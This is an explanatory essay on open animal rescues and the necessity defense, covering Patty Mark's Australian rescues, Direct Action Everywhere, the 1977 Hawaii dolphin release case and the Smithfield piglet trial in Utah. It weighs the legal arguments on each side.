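# Open rescue and the necessity defense, from animal liberation trials to AI models

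## What open rescue is and what the necessity defense requires

In an open rescue, animal rights activists enter a farm, slaughterhouse or laboratory without the owner's permission, film the conditions inside, carry out some of the animals, and later publish the footage under their own names. Activists in Australia developed the practice in the early 1990s, and groups in Europe, New Zealand and the Americas have since copied it. Because the rescuers show their faces and admit what they did, the dispute in court is usually over whether taking the animals was a crime rather than who took them. Many defendants have relied on necessity, the claim that a person broke the law to prevent a greater harm when no adequate lawful alternative existed.

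In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), as published by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a California appeals court gave a fairly neutral definition of open rescue. The court described a nonviolent tactic in which activists enter private commercial property without permission to document the animals' condition and, if necessary, remove those that urgently need a veterinarian. They then share their photographs and video with the public and the police. The definition omits the complaint to the authorities that usually comes before a removal and the trial that often comes after it, both of which matter a good deal to the legal argument.

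### The usual steps

A 2001 rescue by the US group Compassion Over Killing went through most of the stages in order. The group asked for a tour of an egg complex in Cecilton, Maryland, where ISE-America kept 800,000 hens in wire cages, up to ten to a cage. The company refused. Over about a month, investigators went in repeatedly at night and filmed hens that could not reach food or water, and live hens sharing cages with decomposing ones. They asked the local authorities to prosecute the company for cruelty, but the authorities took no action. On May 23 the investigators carried out eight sick and injured hens. Two weeks later they held a press conference, with an 18-minute film, a website and a statement from a veterinarian who had watched the footage. Davis (2015), in *Open Rescues*, takes this sequence from the group's own news release, so it is the rescuers' version.

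Rescuers are supposed to get the animals veterinary care immediately after removing them. Patty Mark, the Australian who founded the movement, told the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the impact of animal rights activism on Victorian agriculture* (2019) about a night in a chicken shed near Werribee when she called the police herself. By her account, the officers who came at midnight helped collect the crippled birds and let the rescuers drive up to the shed door, and 52 birds went to a local vet.

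More often the police arrest the rescuers, and the last stage is a trial. Mark's team planned for this. As Davis describes their method, they called the police, let themselves be arrested, and used their prosecution for trespass and theft to make a case against battery farming (keeping hens in rows of small cages).

Masked raiders, such as those of the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), also free animals, but they hide their identities so they can escape arrest and raid again. The ALF also defends destroying property and aims to do its targets economic damage, while Mark's teams vowed non-violence and gave their names on camera before they began.

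### From Corowa to Berkeley

Mark founded Animal Liberation Victoria in 1978 and campaigned lawfully for fifteen years through marches, petitions, school talks, and meetings with, as she remembers it, every state agriculture minister of the period. She told the Parliament of Victoria that state cruelty law was the obstacle because it gave farmers a defense if they followed an official code of practice, and the codes permitted the cages.

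In 1993 a worker called Mark from a large egg farm in Corowa, New South Wales, just across the border from Victoria. Hens there were falling through gaps beneath the cages into an enclosed manure pit, where they starved, and the worker said other employees used them for target practice at lunch. Mark did not quite believe it. A friend, Diana Simpson, went into the pit at night with a video camera and filmed hens sinking in liquid manure. Mark then went in with a television crew and brought out 21 hens, and the broadcaster Derryn Hinch ran the story nationally as "The Dungeons of Alpine Poultry." According to *Fierce and Fearless*, the Unbound Project's profile of Mark, it never crossed her mind to carry out the rescue secretly.

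Accounts differ slightly on when and where the first open rescue took place. Mark (2023), in *Open Rescues Began in 1994*, recalls the campaign beginning at a caged egg farm in Meredith, Victoria, where her group went on to make more than 30 rescues. The Corowa entry came first, and the sustained campaign in Victoria followed within months.

The idea reached the United States in June 1999, at a two-day forum on direct action in Machipongo, Virginia. Davis organized the forum as president of United Poultry Concerns. She was inspired by the philosopher Tom Regan, who thought that people who liberate animals should identify themselves, for both strategic and psychological reasons. Most attendees had assumed the opposite, reasoning that a rescuer who avoids arrest can free more animals, and many were skeptical.

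Two videos changed the mood. One showed an ALF raid on the University of Minnesota that April, in which masked figures in black, filmed from a distance, removed more than 100 rats, mice, pigeons and salamanders. The other showed Mark's team lifting hens out of manure, close enough for viewers to see the birds' faces and the rescuers' hands. The audience overwhelmingly preferred the Australian film. This was not a controlled comparison, because the films differed in camera work, species and setting (a filthy shed versus a clean laboratory) as well as in masks, but it persuaded the audience. In 2001 three US groups carried out open rescues at egg farms, taking 11 hens in Minnesota, 8 in Maryland and 34 in Ohio.

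The tactic became rarer in the United States after the middle of that decade. Direct Action Everywhere (DxE), which began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, revived it. Its founders included Wayne Hsiung, who had just left corporate law (Roemer, 2026, *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*), and Priya Sawhney (San Francisco State University, *Alum Priya Sawhney Puts Her Body on the Line*). In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Hsiung (2014) credits Mark with "the strategic blueprint" for DxE's first investigation. DxE added mass participation and a much more deliberate interest in the courtroom. Its activists want courts and legislatures to recognize a "right to rescue," a legal right to remove animals in distress from private property.

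### Why rescuers show their faces, and what critics say

Mark's own reason for openness is moral. She told the Victorian inquiry that she was brought up never to lie, and she believes the activity inside the sheds is what needs exposing. Openness is also meant to persuade. Viewers who see an ordinary person lifting out a dying bird may start to ask what is wrong with the farm, while those who see a masked raider may wonder about the raider instead.

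Hsiung's reasons have more to do with resources. Activists used to film inside farms by getting jobs there and carrying hidden cameras, but by 2014 farms were screening applicants closely and the industry was lobbying for "ag-gag" laws, which restrict undercover filming. An open investigation requires a smartphone and some courage. It also lets activists follow one animal from the shed to a better life, which gives the story an ending. But Hsiung warns that rescuers without a community behind them may get no attention and still be punished severely.

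The sharpest criticism comes from inside the movement. In *A Critique of Open Rescues*, first published in January 2015, Wrenn doubts that shocking footage has the effect activists want. Decades of welfare campaigning have taught the public to respond to pictures of suffering by donating money or buying "humane" products, and Wrenn sees no reason why DxE's pictures would lead viewers to veganism instead. Activists have gathered similar footage since the 1970s. Wrenn argues that the rescues save few animals, which farms immediately replace, and that the remaining benefit is good fundraising material. Wrenn also compares the images to pornography because they show degraded bodies to a privileged viewer and may reinforce the attitude they are meant to change.

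Wrenn is right about the numbers. The three American rescues of 2001 freed 53 hens, at a time when ISE-America alone held 5.6 million. No rescuer claims to be emptying the farms, so the defense of the tactic has to rest on its effect on people. One worry is that shocked viewers will switch to "humane" products. DxE's answer is that it has also filmed at farms that sell under welfare labels, which should discourage viewers from buying those products. Wrenn replies that larger organizations already do this. This dispute is harder to settle because neither Wrenn nor Hsiung's post offers any measurement of how viewers of open rescue footage behave.

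Some of Mark's testimony supports Wrenn's case. Mark told the Victorian inquiry that her group's early promotion of free-range eggs had only helped to establish "another industry of abuse." She had also gone back into one shed after about 25 years and found it worse, though she thought public awareness had changed.

Farmers have a different objection, that strangers who walk from barn to barn can carry disease. When several hundred DxE activists came to Sunrise Farms, an egg producer in Sonoma County, California, in 2018, an owner told them they were a biosecurity risk to his birds. The court in *People v. Hsiung* recorded the defense's reply that everyone entering the barns wore protective gear approved by a veterinarian. Mark says her own teams wear suits and disinfect their feet, and that in more than 100 facilities she has seen a farm's own disinfectant tray about twice.

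This seems a decent answer for a trained team of five or six. It is weaker for a crowd, and it covers only disease that people carry in. Taking possibly sick birds out is a separate risk, and California restricts the removal of livestock from slaughterhouse pens to stop disease from spreading. The risk of spreading disease also matters legally, because a necessity defense fails if the rescue created a greater danger than the one it averted.

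### Animals as property, and the lesser evil

United States law treats animals as property. A hen belongs to the egg company much as her cage does, so a person who carries her off has taken the company's property. Prosecutors therefore choose among the ordinary property crimes: trespass for entering or staying without permission, theft for taking the animal, and burglary for entering a building in order to steal. The penalties can seem out of proportion to the value of what was taken. *Voluntary Prosecution and the Case of Animal Rescue* (Marceau, Hsiung and Seitz, 2024) recounts that two activists, one of them Hsiung, went to trial facing up to ten years in prison for removing two piglets from a Utah farm.

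California makes it a crime for anyone in charge of an animal, including its owner, to subject it to needless suffering or deny it proper food, drink or shelter. But police, prosecutors and humane officers enforce that law, and it gives passers-by no general permission to step in, so rescuers turn to the necessity defense.

Necessity is an old common-law doctrine, meaning judges developed it case by case. The textbook examples are a starving person who steals food and a prisoner who escapes to avoid an imminent assault. Christopher Berry, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings court cases to change the legal status of animals, uses the example of someone who breaks a car window to save an overheating baby. In each case the person did everything that makes up the crime, but is not punished because obeying the law would have been worse.

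### The dog in the hot car

When a California jury may consider necessity, the judge reads it a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant must prove all six elements in the instruction, but only to the standard of "more likely than not," which is far lower than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the prosecution needs for a conviction. Suppose that on a hot afternoon a woman smashes the window of a parked car and lifts out a collapsing dog.

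1. *She acted in an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.* The dog may be minutes from death. When Los Angeles officials warned the public about this in 2017, LAist reported the city attorney's figure of 15 minutes for brain damage. Whether a dog is "someone else" is a real question, and the next few paragraphs return to it.
2. *She had no adequate legal alternative.* The doors are locked, the owner is nowhere in sight and the police are half an hour away. If the owner is loading groceries two cars along, this element fails.
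3. *Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.* A broken window weighs little against a death. The answer might change if a child were sitting under the glass.
4. *She actually believed that the act was necessary.* A thief who was after the laptop on the seat, and noticed the dog later, has no defense.
5. *A reasonable person would have believed it too.* Sincerity is not enough if the engine was running, the air conditioning was on and the dog was merely asleep.
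6. *She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.* She cannot be the one who locked the dog in.

The word "emergency" in the first element requires what lawyers call imminence, meaning that the harm is about to happen and no time remains for lawful remedies. The woman at the car easily meets this requirement, but open rescuers have great difficulty doing so. To show that they had no lawful alternative, they investigate, collect veterinary opinions and complain to the authorities, which takes weeks or months. A judge can then treat those months as proof that there was no emergency, which is roughly how the California court ruled in 2026. The two elements conflict whenever the harm is continuous and officials decline to act, and this conflict causes the difficulty more than bad planning does.

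Kristen Stilt, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today that defendants should still have to prove every element of the necessity defense, but that no judge should bar them from trying merely because they acted to save an animal. Stilt and Matthew Liebman of the University of San Francisco argue that the defense should apply to rescues from agricultural facilities (Stilt and Liebman 2025). The trial judge in Hsiung's case limited the defense to preventing harm to humans, and the appeals court left open whether it also covers animals.

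In practice, the woman in California would not need the necessity defense. Under the California Legislature's *AB 797* (2016), a person who breaks into a car to save an animal is not criminally liable, or civilly liable for the damage, if she meets conditions that follow the common-law elements quite closely. The car must be locked or the animal otherwise out of reach. The rescuer must reasonably believe the animal is in imminent danger, contact the police, the fire department, animal control or 911 before breaking in, and use no more force than necessary. She must then wait nearby and hand the animal over to the responding officer. Other states have similar laws. Rosengard (2023) lists much the same conditions as typical and remarks that such laws implicitly recognize an individual animal's right not to suffer unlawful maltreatment.

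Farm rescuers rely heavily on the comparison with hot-car laws. A National Geographic article, quoted in We Animals Media's *National Geographic Features Our Open Rescue Photography*, describes them as modeling their claimed right on these laws, and California's version is known as the Right to Rescue Act. The comparison does show that legislators have accepted that an animal's suffering can outweigh an owner's property.

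The hot-car law doesn't establish everything open rescuers want it to. Someone who rescues a dog from a hot car surrenders it within the hour, while open rescuers generally intend never to return the animal. The legislature also specified that the section doesn't prohibit transporting farm animals in vehicles built for that purpose. A prosecutor can argue that if lawmakers had wanted to protect rescues from barns, they would have said so. The defense can point out that, apart from the car-rescue provision itself, the law leaves existing liabilities and immunities unchanged. Necessity therefore still covers whatever it covered before the law took effect in 2017.

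### What the judge decides first

A defendant can argue necessity to the jury only if the judge allows it. The judge bases that decision on an offer of proof, usually made before trial, in which the defense sets out the evidence it would present on each element.

In principle, the judge only screens the evidence and does not decide whether the defendant is telling the truth. In California, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury that believed the evidence could find that the defense more likely than not applies. The federal rule in the western states is similar. Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, the judge reads the evidence in the way most favorable to the defendant, but the evidence must still establish every element of the defense.

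No court has so far let an open rescuer past this screening to present the necessity defense to a jury, according to Swanson in *Balancing the Evils of Industrialized Animal Agriculture*. Once a judge rules out the defense, the judge may well also decide that the condition of the animals is irrelevant, which leaves jurors knowing little about why the rescuers broke in. *Establishing (Non)Human Significance*, a student note in the Michigan State Law Review, finds that judges typically exclude the videos that rescuers made.

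James (2014) argues in *When is Rescue Necessary?* that judges are too strict about the necessity defense, and that in close cases they should let juries resolve the tension in a body of law that both protects animals and permits their exploitation. In a passage that California Corrections Crisis (2019) quotes, James explains that the defense tends to fail because judges rarely weigh the animal's suffering openly against the owner's interests. They assume that the farming practice behind the suffering was legal, so they never count the suffering as a harm. James therefore advises rescuers to take only animals that are suffering from clearly illegal treatment, and to document that treatment.

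Judges have a serious reason for their caution. Necessity is meant for situations that the legislature did not foresee, and courts refuse it where lawmakers have already made the choice that the defendant wants to revisit. One California woman kept dozens of cats to save them from being put down, and could not plead necessity because state law expressly authorizes the euthanasia of cats. Protesters who obstruct abortion clinics cannot plead it either. If juries could excuse a trespass because they disliked a lawful industry, they could in effect veto legislation. This seems a good argument against using necessity to challenge standard practices such as lawful caging. It is much weaker against the rescue of a bird that someone is leaving to die of thirst, because the legislature has already made that treatment illegal.

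Courts have also stretched the defense for sympathetic humans. In a 1998 case, a homeless man in California won the right to have a jury instructed on necessity after he broke a ban on sleeping in a park. The harm he avoided was lack of sleep, which he must have foreseen.

### Other routes to an acquittal

Judges often block the necessity defense, so defendants also prepare what Faunalytics' *Effective Legal Strategies For Defending Animal Activists* calls "Plan-B" defenses. Most of these deny an element of the crime, one of the facts the prosecution must prove. Theft, for example, requires an intent to steal and an object that is somebody's property, and some theft charges depend on the object's value. A defendant can argue that she meant to get a sick animal treated, or that a dying piglet had no commercial value.

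A defendant who pleads necessity accepts that the elements of the crime are present and asks to be excused, while one who denies an element claims that no crime took place. Denying an element doesn't require the judge's permission, because the prosecution carries the burden of proof from the start. The Utah jury that acquitted the piglet rescuers in 2022 had no necessity defense before it.

Mistake of law is a narrower defense. Being wrong about the law is ordinarily no excuse, except for crimes of specific intent, which require a purpose beyond doing the act itself. California's trespass statute includes offenses with and without this requirement. Refusing to leave private property when the owner asks requires only that the person knowingly stay. The offense of entering land to interfere with a business also requires that purpose, so a good-faith but mistaken belief that one was acting lawfully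 may show that the purpose was missing.

A 2005 California case about marijuana illustrates the distinction. The defendant honestly believed that the state's medical marijuana law allowed his sales. That belief was no defense to the charge of selling, but it could be a defense to conspiracy, because a conspirator has to intend to break the law. In 2026 the appeals court overturned two of Hsiung's three convictions on the same reasoning. Mistake of law applies to fewer crimes than necessity does, but it requires only a sincere belief, not a real emergency. However, a judge can refuse the instruction if the defendant knew of facts that made the belief wholly unreasonable.

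Jury nullification happens when jurors believe that a defendant is guilty under the law as the judge has explained it, but acquit anyway. It is not a legal defense. Judges do not tell jurors that they can do this, and lawyers generally may not ask them to, but nobody can stop them because jurors give no reasons for a verdict and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. Marceau and colleagues write that rural jurors have voted to acquit animal rescuers partly because they found the prosecutions unseemly and unnecessary. Some of those votes may have been nullification, but jurors who disliked the case could equally have been quicker to find a reasonable doubt about intent or value. The verdict is the same either way, which is a reason to be careful about what any single acquittal proves.

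### Accepting punishment or pleading not guilty

On one old view of civil disobedience, a protester should break the law openly and accept the penalty, because willingness to be punished shows respect for law in general. California judges have used this view against necessity claims. In a 1985 case about people who trespassed at a nuclear missile plant, Justice Clinton White acknowledged the Boston Tea Party and the Underground Railroad, but wrote that those who defy valid laws must be "prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions" and hope that historians will judge them kindly. The court in *People v. Hsiung* quoted the passage with approval.

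Open rescuers act in public and expect to be arrested, but they plead not guilty and try to win. Some theorists consider this a tactical error. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued in 1971 that protesters would be unwise to seek acquittals because the conviction is part of the message. Marceau and colleagues disagree. They call the strategy "voluntary prosecution" and trace it back to Susan B. Anthony's trial for voting in the 1870s. They argue that the public already understands a criminal trial as a righteous accuser confronting a wrongdoer, and that an unapologetic defendant can reverse the roles. In their view, an acquittal is better publicity than a conviction, and either is better than no trial. Direct Action Everywhere's *Right to Rescue* similarly describes the cases as an opportunity to tell the animals' stories and expose the industry.

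The authors are not neutral, since Hsiung has been a defendant in several of these cases and Marceau was his lawyer on appeal. But they acknowledge that prosecution is a life-altering misfortune for most people, that being able to seek it is a privilege, and that it will do the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged.

Mark went to jail twice, for five days in 1997 and ten in 1998. The second time was because she refused to sign bail papers promising to stay away from an egg farm that her team had investigated at least 23 times. She refuses on principle to pay fines for rescuing animals, though she pays her parking tickets promptly. At the 2019 inquiry, she told the committee that, in her mind and heart, what she was doing was not illegal. A few minutes later, a member of parliament asked her whether good intentions give people the right to break the law, and she said yes.

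## The Hawaii dolphin release of 1977

In 1980, an appeals court in Hawaii rejected a necessity defense based on protecting two dolphins, thirteen years before Patty Mark's team rescued hens at Corowa. The University of Hawaii had kept the dolphins, Kea and Puka, in tanks at its marine laboratory in Kewalo Basin, Honolulu, until two of their caretakers helped release them into the sea in 1977. To decide the appeal, the court had to rule on whether an animal counts as someone under the necessity defense.

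### The release

According to the Intermediate Court of Appeals of Hawaii in *State of Hawaii v. Kenneth Le Vasseur* (1980), LeVasseur joined the laboratory in January 1975 as an undergraduate research assistant and moved into rooms there that May. He cleaned and repaired the tanks, fed the dolphins and swam with them. On May 27, 1977, the laboratory dismissed him and gave him 30 days to move out. Before dawn on May 29, he and four or five others lifted the dolphins out of their tanks, drove them about fifty miles to Yokohama Bay, on the northwest side of Oahu, and released them. LeVasseur testified that he wanted the dolphins to choose whether to return to captivity.

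Steven Sipman, who also had a room at the laboratory in exchange for cleaning tanks, took part. Neither man hid what he had done. Five weeks later, Time reported that a grand jury had indicted them both and that they argued the dolphins were "slaves." The release therefore had the public admission that defines an open rescue, but not the complaint to the authorities that usually precedes one.

The laboratory's director, Louis Herman, told Time that his staff had been teaching the dolphins to understand two-word sentences made of computer beeps. The research had cost close to $500,000, and the dolphins were about to move on to three words. LeVasseur (2000) wrote in *Dolphins head to new prison camp* that the laboratory had lost its federal science funding in 1976 and that its facilities had deteriorated unacceptably. Herman (2000) replied in *Maui will be home to safe dolphin habitat* that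 the laboratory never lost its funding, and that it had dismissed the two men because colleagues complained of their disruptive behavior.

LeVasseur testified that he had been researching a release for a year and had settled on it a month beforehand, which would mean he made up his mind before he lost his job. This was a good answer to the suspicion of revenge that the timing invites, but it was very bad for a necessity defense, which requires an emergency.

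### Whether a dolphin is "another"

LeVasseur was tried first, and separately. The philosopher Mary Midgley discusses the trial in *Is a Dolphin a Person?* (1996), relying on an account by Gavin Daws. According to Midgley, the defense lawyer told the jury that the laboratory had overworked the dolphins, cut their food, taken away their toys and deprived them of company. Puka had started refusing experimental sessions, then harming herself, and had finally become lethargic. LeVasseur feared that Puka would die.

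Hawaii's penal code calls necessity "choice of evils." The statute justified conduct that a person "believes to be necessary to avoid an imminent harm or evil," so long as the harm threatened was "to himself or to another." It set three further conditions:

- The harm avoided had to be "greater than that sought to be prevented by the law" defining the offense.
- Neither the code nor the law defining the offense could already provide "exceptions or defenses dealing with the specific situation involved."
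- No "legislative purpose to exclude the justification claimed" could otherwise plainly appear.

A second subsection withdrew the defense in prosecutions for reckless or negligent crimes if the defendant had been reckless or negligent, respectively, in causing the situation or in judging what it required. The current text, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, is nearly the same, but with gender-neutral wording and an added subsection on prison escapes.

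LeVasseur was in no danger, so he needed a dolphin to count as "another." The code defined that word as "any other person," including, where relevant, the United States, the State of Hawaii and other governments. It defined a person as a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. Judge Doi ruled at trial that dolphins were property, not persons. If dolphins qualified, he said, orangutans, chimpanzees, dogs and cats would come next, and "I don't know at what level you say intelligence is insufficient." He also denied the defense's request to argue in federal court that the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, might protect dolphins.

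The appeals court agreed with Doi on "another," which seems right as a reading of the statute. LeVasseur had argued that endangered dolphins should fall within "another" because nothing in the code dealt with them. But the condition he relied on only narrows the defense, by excluding situations for which the legislature has already written a rule, and doesn't expand the group of beings a defendant may protect.

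Midgley objects that "person" has never simply meant "human being." The word comes from the Latin for an actor's mask. Roman law did not apply it to slaves, American law applies it to companies, and in 1931 a Massachusetts court held that a statute about jurors who were persons "qualified to vote" did not include women. On this view, a judge who finds the word's meaning obvious has noticed only who is usually treated as a person. Midgley thinks that the capacity for feeling and deep relationships should matter more than intelligence, and that even a very clever computer would have no moral claim on anyone unless it seemed to be conscious and have emotions.

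This argument works well against Doi's remark about intelligence but less well against a statutory definition. If the law can create persons, as Midgley says, then the Hawaii legislature had created some and left dolphins out. In 2002 a Hawaii court applied the definition just as strictly to a human case. It held that a fetus was not "another" either, so a man could not justify abusing his girlfriend by saying he was protecting the fetus.

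The definition still gives animals some indirect protection. The statute requires a harm to another person, and losing one's property is a harm. Its official commentary gives the example of a driver who goes out at night without proper lights to get help for a fire, and does not mention anyone inside the burning building. Stilt and Liebman compare farm rescues to saving a dog drowning in a neighbor's pool. In Hawaii, a trespasser who pulled out the dog could presumably argue that she had spared the neighbor a loss. She could not argue this if the neighbor had thrown the dog in, so the definition protects an animal least when its owner hurts it.

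### The United States as the victim

The court took the second argument from LeVasseur's lawyers more seriously. The definition of "another" included the United States, and federal law contained a policy against mistreating laboratory animals. The lawyers argued that LeVasseur had therefore protected the United States from a violation of its own policy by freeing Kea and Puka.

The court was unsure whether the Marine Mammal Protection Act covered the dolphins, because the university had acquired both before the act took effect in December 1972. It had no doubt that the Animal Welfare Act covered them. Regulations under that act set standards for housing, feeding and care, and a laboratory that broke them could face civil penalties of up to $1,000 a day. The court accepted that this amounted to a national policy of protecting animals like Kea and Puka.

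LeVasseur still lost, for two reasons that the opinion does not clearly separate. First, he had other options. He knew of places that could have held the dolphins temporarily, including a Navy laboratory and Sea Life Park, yet he chose the open ocean. He had also planned for a year without writing to or calling the federal government, and he never explained why. Second, the court held "as a matter of law" that his theft was at least as great an evil as the alleged violation of federal policy, and the statute required the harm avoided to be greater than the harm done.

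The court's point about other options is much stronger than its other point. A person who has a year to make a telephone call is not in an emergency. If the court had relied on that point alone, its ruling would have left room for a rescuer who had reported the conditions without result. The court did limit its holding to "the instant circumstances," so a later defendant whose complaint had been ignored could still argue that their case was different.

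### Weighing theft against cruelty

The appeals court did not explain why theft weighed at least as much. According to Midgley, the trial judge reasoned that cruelty to animals was only a misdemeanor, while this theft was a felony. That comparison is easy to apply, but it doesn't fit the statute very well, because the statute requires weighing the harm in a particular case and offense grades only rank types of crime. The fire in the commentary's example might not involve a crime, and the driver would still be justified even though the fire had no offense grade to compare.

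The commentary also assigns the weighing to "the court and the jury", but it states that a defendant's belief that a law is immoral or unwise is no defense, and that courts should give great weight to the legislature's decision to make something a crime. This is the best justification for what the court did, because if each jury could decide for itself whether research is worth an animal's distress, a laboratory's ownership of its animals would depend on who was on the jury.

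A law against cruelty would change the balance less than one might expect. The Animal Welfare Act was already such a law, and LeVasseur invoked it and lost. A defendant could make the same argument from Hawaii's own cruelty law, since the definition of "another" also lists the state. That law would help to show that the legislature regards the suffering as an evil, and where serious cruelty is a felony, the trial judge's reason would no longer apply. But a cruelty law also lets the rescuer report the cruelty to the authorities, and the better they enforce it, the harder it is to claim that theft was the only way to stop the cruelty.

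The legal scholar Gary Francione attributes the outcome to the treatment of animals as property. In *Personhood, Property and Legal Competence* (1993), he argues that judges compare a human interest backed by a legal right, usually ownership, with an animal interest backed by none, so the animal virtually always loses. Francione describes the court as having ranked the theft alongside the death of the dolphins, but the evil the court weighed was the alleged violation of federal policy, not the dolphins' deaths. Midgley noticed that if the victim's point of view does not count, one has to ask how badly cruelty to a dolphin injures the United States, even though that injury is not what makes cruelty wrong.

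Legislators can, however, put an animal's safety ahead of property rights in a particular situation without making the animal a legal person, as California did with its hot-car law.

### The belief that he had permission

LeVasseur also tried a defense specific to theft, claiming he believed the owner or the law had authorized him to take the dolphins. His lawyer subpoenaed the laboratory's records and the university's rules on dolphin care, hoping to find a rule that allowed a release in an emergency, and admitted in court that this was a "fishing expedition." The trial judge quashed the subpoena. The appeals court upheld that decision because the defense had shown no sign that such a rule existed, and said the idea of a rule permitting a secret release into the ocean "strains credulity."

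The fact that LeVasseur gained nothing from the release did not help him either. The trial judge told the jury that the dolphins were property, and that to "deprive" an owner means to make it unlikely that the owner will recover the property. Releasing the dolphins into the Pacific Ocean made their recovery unlikely.

### What became of the men and the dolphins

The jury convicted LeVasseur of first-degree theft, a felony with a maximum of five years in prison. The judge gave him five years' probation, including six months in jail. The appeals court called the release a "vigilante action that destroyed costly research" and found the sentence fair, but noted that the trial court could still reduce it. According to the author note below LeVasseur's 2000 article, he eventually did 400 hours of community service instead of the jail term. Herman writes that Sipman was convicted of the same crime.

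Both men kept campaigning. Sipman (1995) recalls in *If you're ever in Japan, drink tea* that he was in Tokyo in December 1978, planning protests against the killing of dolphins at Iki Island. When Hiapo, a dolphin at the Kewalo laboratory, died in 2004, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2004) reported that LeVasseur had been pushing for years to have the animals there released.

Nobody has established what happened to Kea and Puka. Herman says he found Kea late the next afternoon near Makua with deep gashes and one eye closed, whistling continuously. An attempt to rescue her the following day failed, and searches by boat and aircraft found neither dolphin. Sipman (1994) says in *Hawaii dolphins lived* that Puka swam away and that volunteers had roughed Kea up slightly while trying to recapture her. By his account, the people trying to recapture the dolphins identified them together about 25 miles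 up the coast five days after the release, and people who knew them from the laboratory saw them again two and a half months later. He adds that witnesses testified under oath to sightings.

Each man had a strong interest in his own version, but Herman's comparisons with other releases suggest the odds of survival were poor. An Australian marine park prepared nine dolphins for a year before releasing them. The only calf died, three others lost so much weight that people had to rescue them, and only one of the remaining five was ever seen again. Kea and Puka had no such preparation. Under a necessity test like California's, which asks whether the rescue created a greater danger than it avoided, those odds would have been a serious problem for LeVasseur even if the judge had accepted that a dolphin was "another." Later open rescuers have a stronger case on this point because they take animals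 to a vet and then to a sanctuary.

### The ruling outside Hawaii

Sullivan (2025) groups LeVasseur's case with decisions in Pennsylvania (2009) and Florida (2013) as examples of courts refusing the defense simply because the threatened harm was to an animal. Sullivan finds this unconvincing because harm to animals is real and often illegal, animals have bodies that can suffer "bodily" harm, and a legislature that wants to exclude them can say so. Jurors would in any case apply ordinary moral standards rather than an activist's.

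This criticism is more persuasive in states that don't define the key word. Hawaii's legislature had defined "another," so the decision is weak authority anywhere without a similar definition. California's standard jury instruction uses "someone" instead. Harvard Law School's *DxE Amicus Brief*, which Kristen Stilt submitted in the Sonoma County prosecution, argues that the defense should cover animals because they are sentient and can suffer bodily harm. The California appeals court left that question open in 2026.

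Other states avoid the problem by not mentioning a victim. Oregon and New York allow emergency measures to prevent an imminent "public or private injury." Public.Law's *ORS 161.200* notes a 1987 ruling that Oregon's defense extends to protecting property. The headnote to *State v. Olson* (1986), a drunk-driving case in the Court of Appeals of Oregon, refers to threats to "human or animal" life, but a headnote is an editor's summary and not part of the ruling.

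The broader wording did not help Roger Troen, who took part in the theft of about 125 animals from a University of Oregon psychology laboratory in October 1986. Mosley reports in *Scientists Praise Conviction For Break-In at Oregon Lab* that defense witnesses testified about the choice of evils for six days at a pretrial hearing, and that the judge said on the seventh day he would hear no more. The Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the limits on Troen's evidence in *State v. Troen* (1990). Sullivan cites the case when discussing a possible rule that the harm prevented must itself be illegal, which would be a large obstacle for anyone objecting to lawful research.

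In New York, Adam Durand filmed himself rescuing eleven hens from an egg farm owned by the supermarket chain Wegmans. The court refused to let him argue necessity, apparently because he put a video online instead of taking his evidence to the authorities. The jury acquitted him of the theft-related charges but convicted him of trespass. He received a one-year sentence, which ended early when an appeals court overturned the conviction on unrelated grounds. Sullivan objects that the judge seems to have added a requirement about motive that New York's statute does not contain. If publicity disqualifies a rescuer, nobody who carries out an open rescue could use the defense.

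## The Smithfield piglet trial in Utah

Besides necessity, Adam Durand's lawyers in New York argued that the hens he took were too sick to be worth anything. *Establishing (Non)Human Significance* credits this argument for his acquittal on the theft-related charges. In October 2022 two members of DxE made much the same argument about two piglets from a Utah farm, and the jury acquitted them on every count. The judge had already refused to let them argue necessity.

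### The night of March 7, 2017

Circle Four Farms, in Beaver County in southwestern Utah, raises more than a million pigs a year. It belongs to Smithfield Foods, the largest pork producer in the United States. DxE wanted to see whether Smithfield had kept a promise, made about ten years earlier, to phase out gestation crates. These are metal pens, about two feet by seven, where pregnant sows cannot turn around.

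Wayne Hsiung, Paul Picklesimer and several other activists entered the complex at night without permission, carrying virtual-reality cameras, which film in every direction. They found rows of sows still in crates, and sick, dead and rotting piglets in the area where the sows give birth. The Intercept's *Activists Acquitted in Trial for Taking Piglets From Smithfield Foods* describes the two piglets they carried out. Both were barely a week old and weighed a fraction of what their littermates did. Lily had a foot injury and could not walk to her food. Lizzie had blood all over her face from her mother's torn nipple. The activists got them veterinary care and found them a home at a sanctuary in Colorado.

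Marceau and colleagues write that the farm was so large that nobody there noticed the loss until the activists gave their footage to the New York Times, which ran a story that July. Smithfield responded that the video appeared to be "highly edited and even staged." The company also said an outside audit had found no mistreatment, and it accused the activists of breaching its rules for keeping disease off its farms.

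Activists had done almost the same thing at the same complex in 2002. Members of the Utah Animal Rights Coalition walked in, filmed the pigs and left with two they thought needed a vet. Prosecutors charged no one. According to The New Republic, a Circle Four spokesman explained at the time that a prosecution "could potentially create more publicity," which was what the activists wanted. The later prosecution did draw publicity.

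### The search for the piglets and the plea offers

In late summer 2017, FBI agents searched two animal sanctuaries for the piglets. The Salt Lake Tribune's *FBI raids animal shelters, searching for piglets rescued from Utah factory farm* (2017) relies on two people who asked not to be named. Armed agents arrived at Ching Farm Rescue in Herriman, Utah, with a warrant for pig DNA, but left without any because, one of them said, the agents "basically were intimidated by the pigs." At Luvin Arms in Erie, Colorado, on August 31, agents cut a piece from each ear of one young pig, which upset onlookers so much that the agents gave up on sampling the others. The FBI confirmed both visits and said a court had authorized them.

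The Intercept identifies the pig in Colorado as Lizzie and reports that the test was meant to confirm that she was Smithfield's property. The agents left both animals at the sanctuary. At trial, an FBI agent testified that about eight agents had worked on the case and that he could not recall more than one agent working on any other theft of property worth less than $100.

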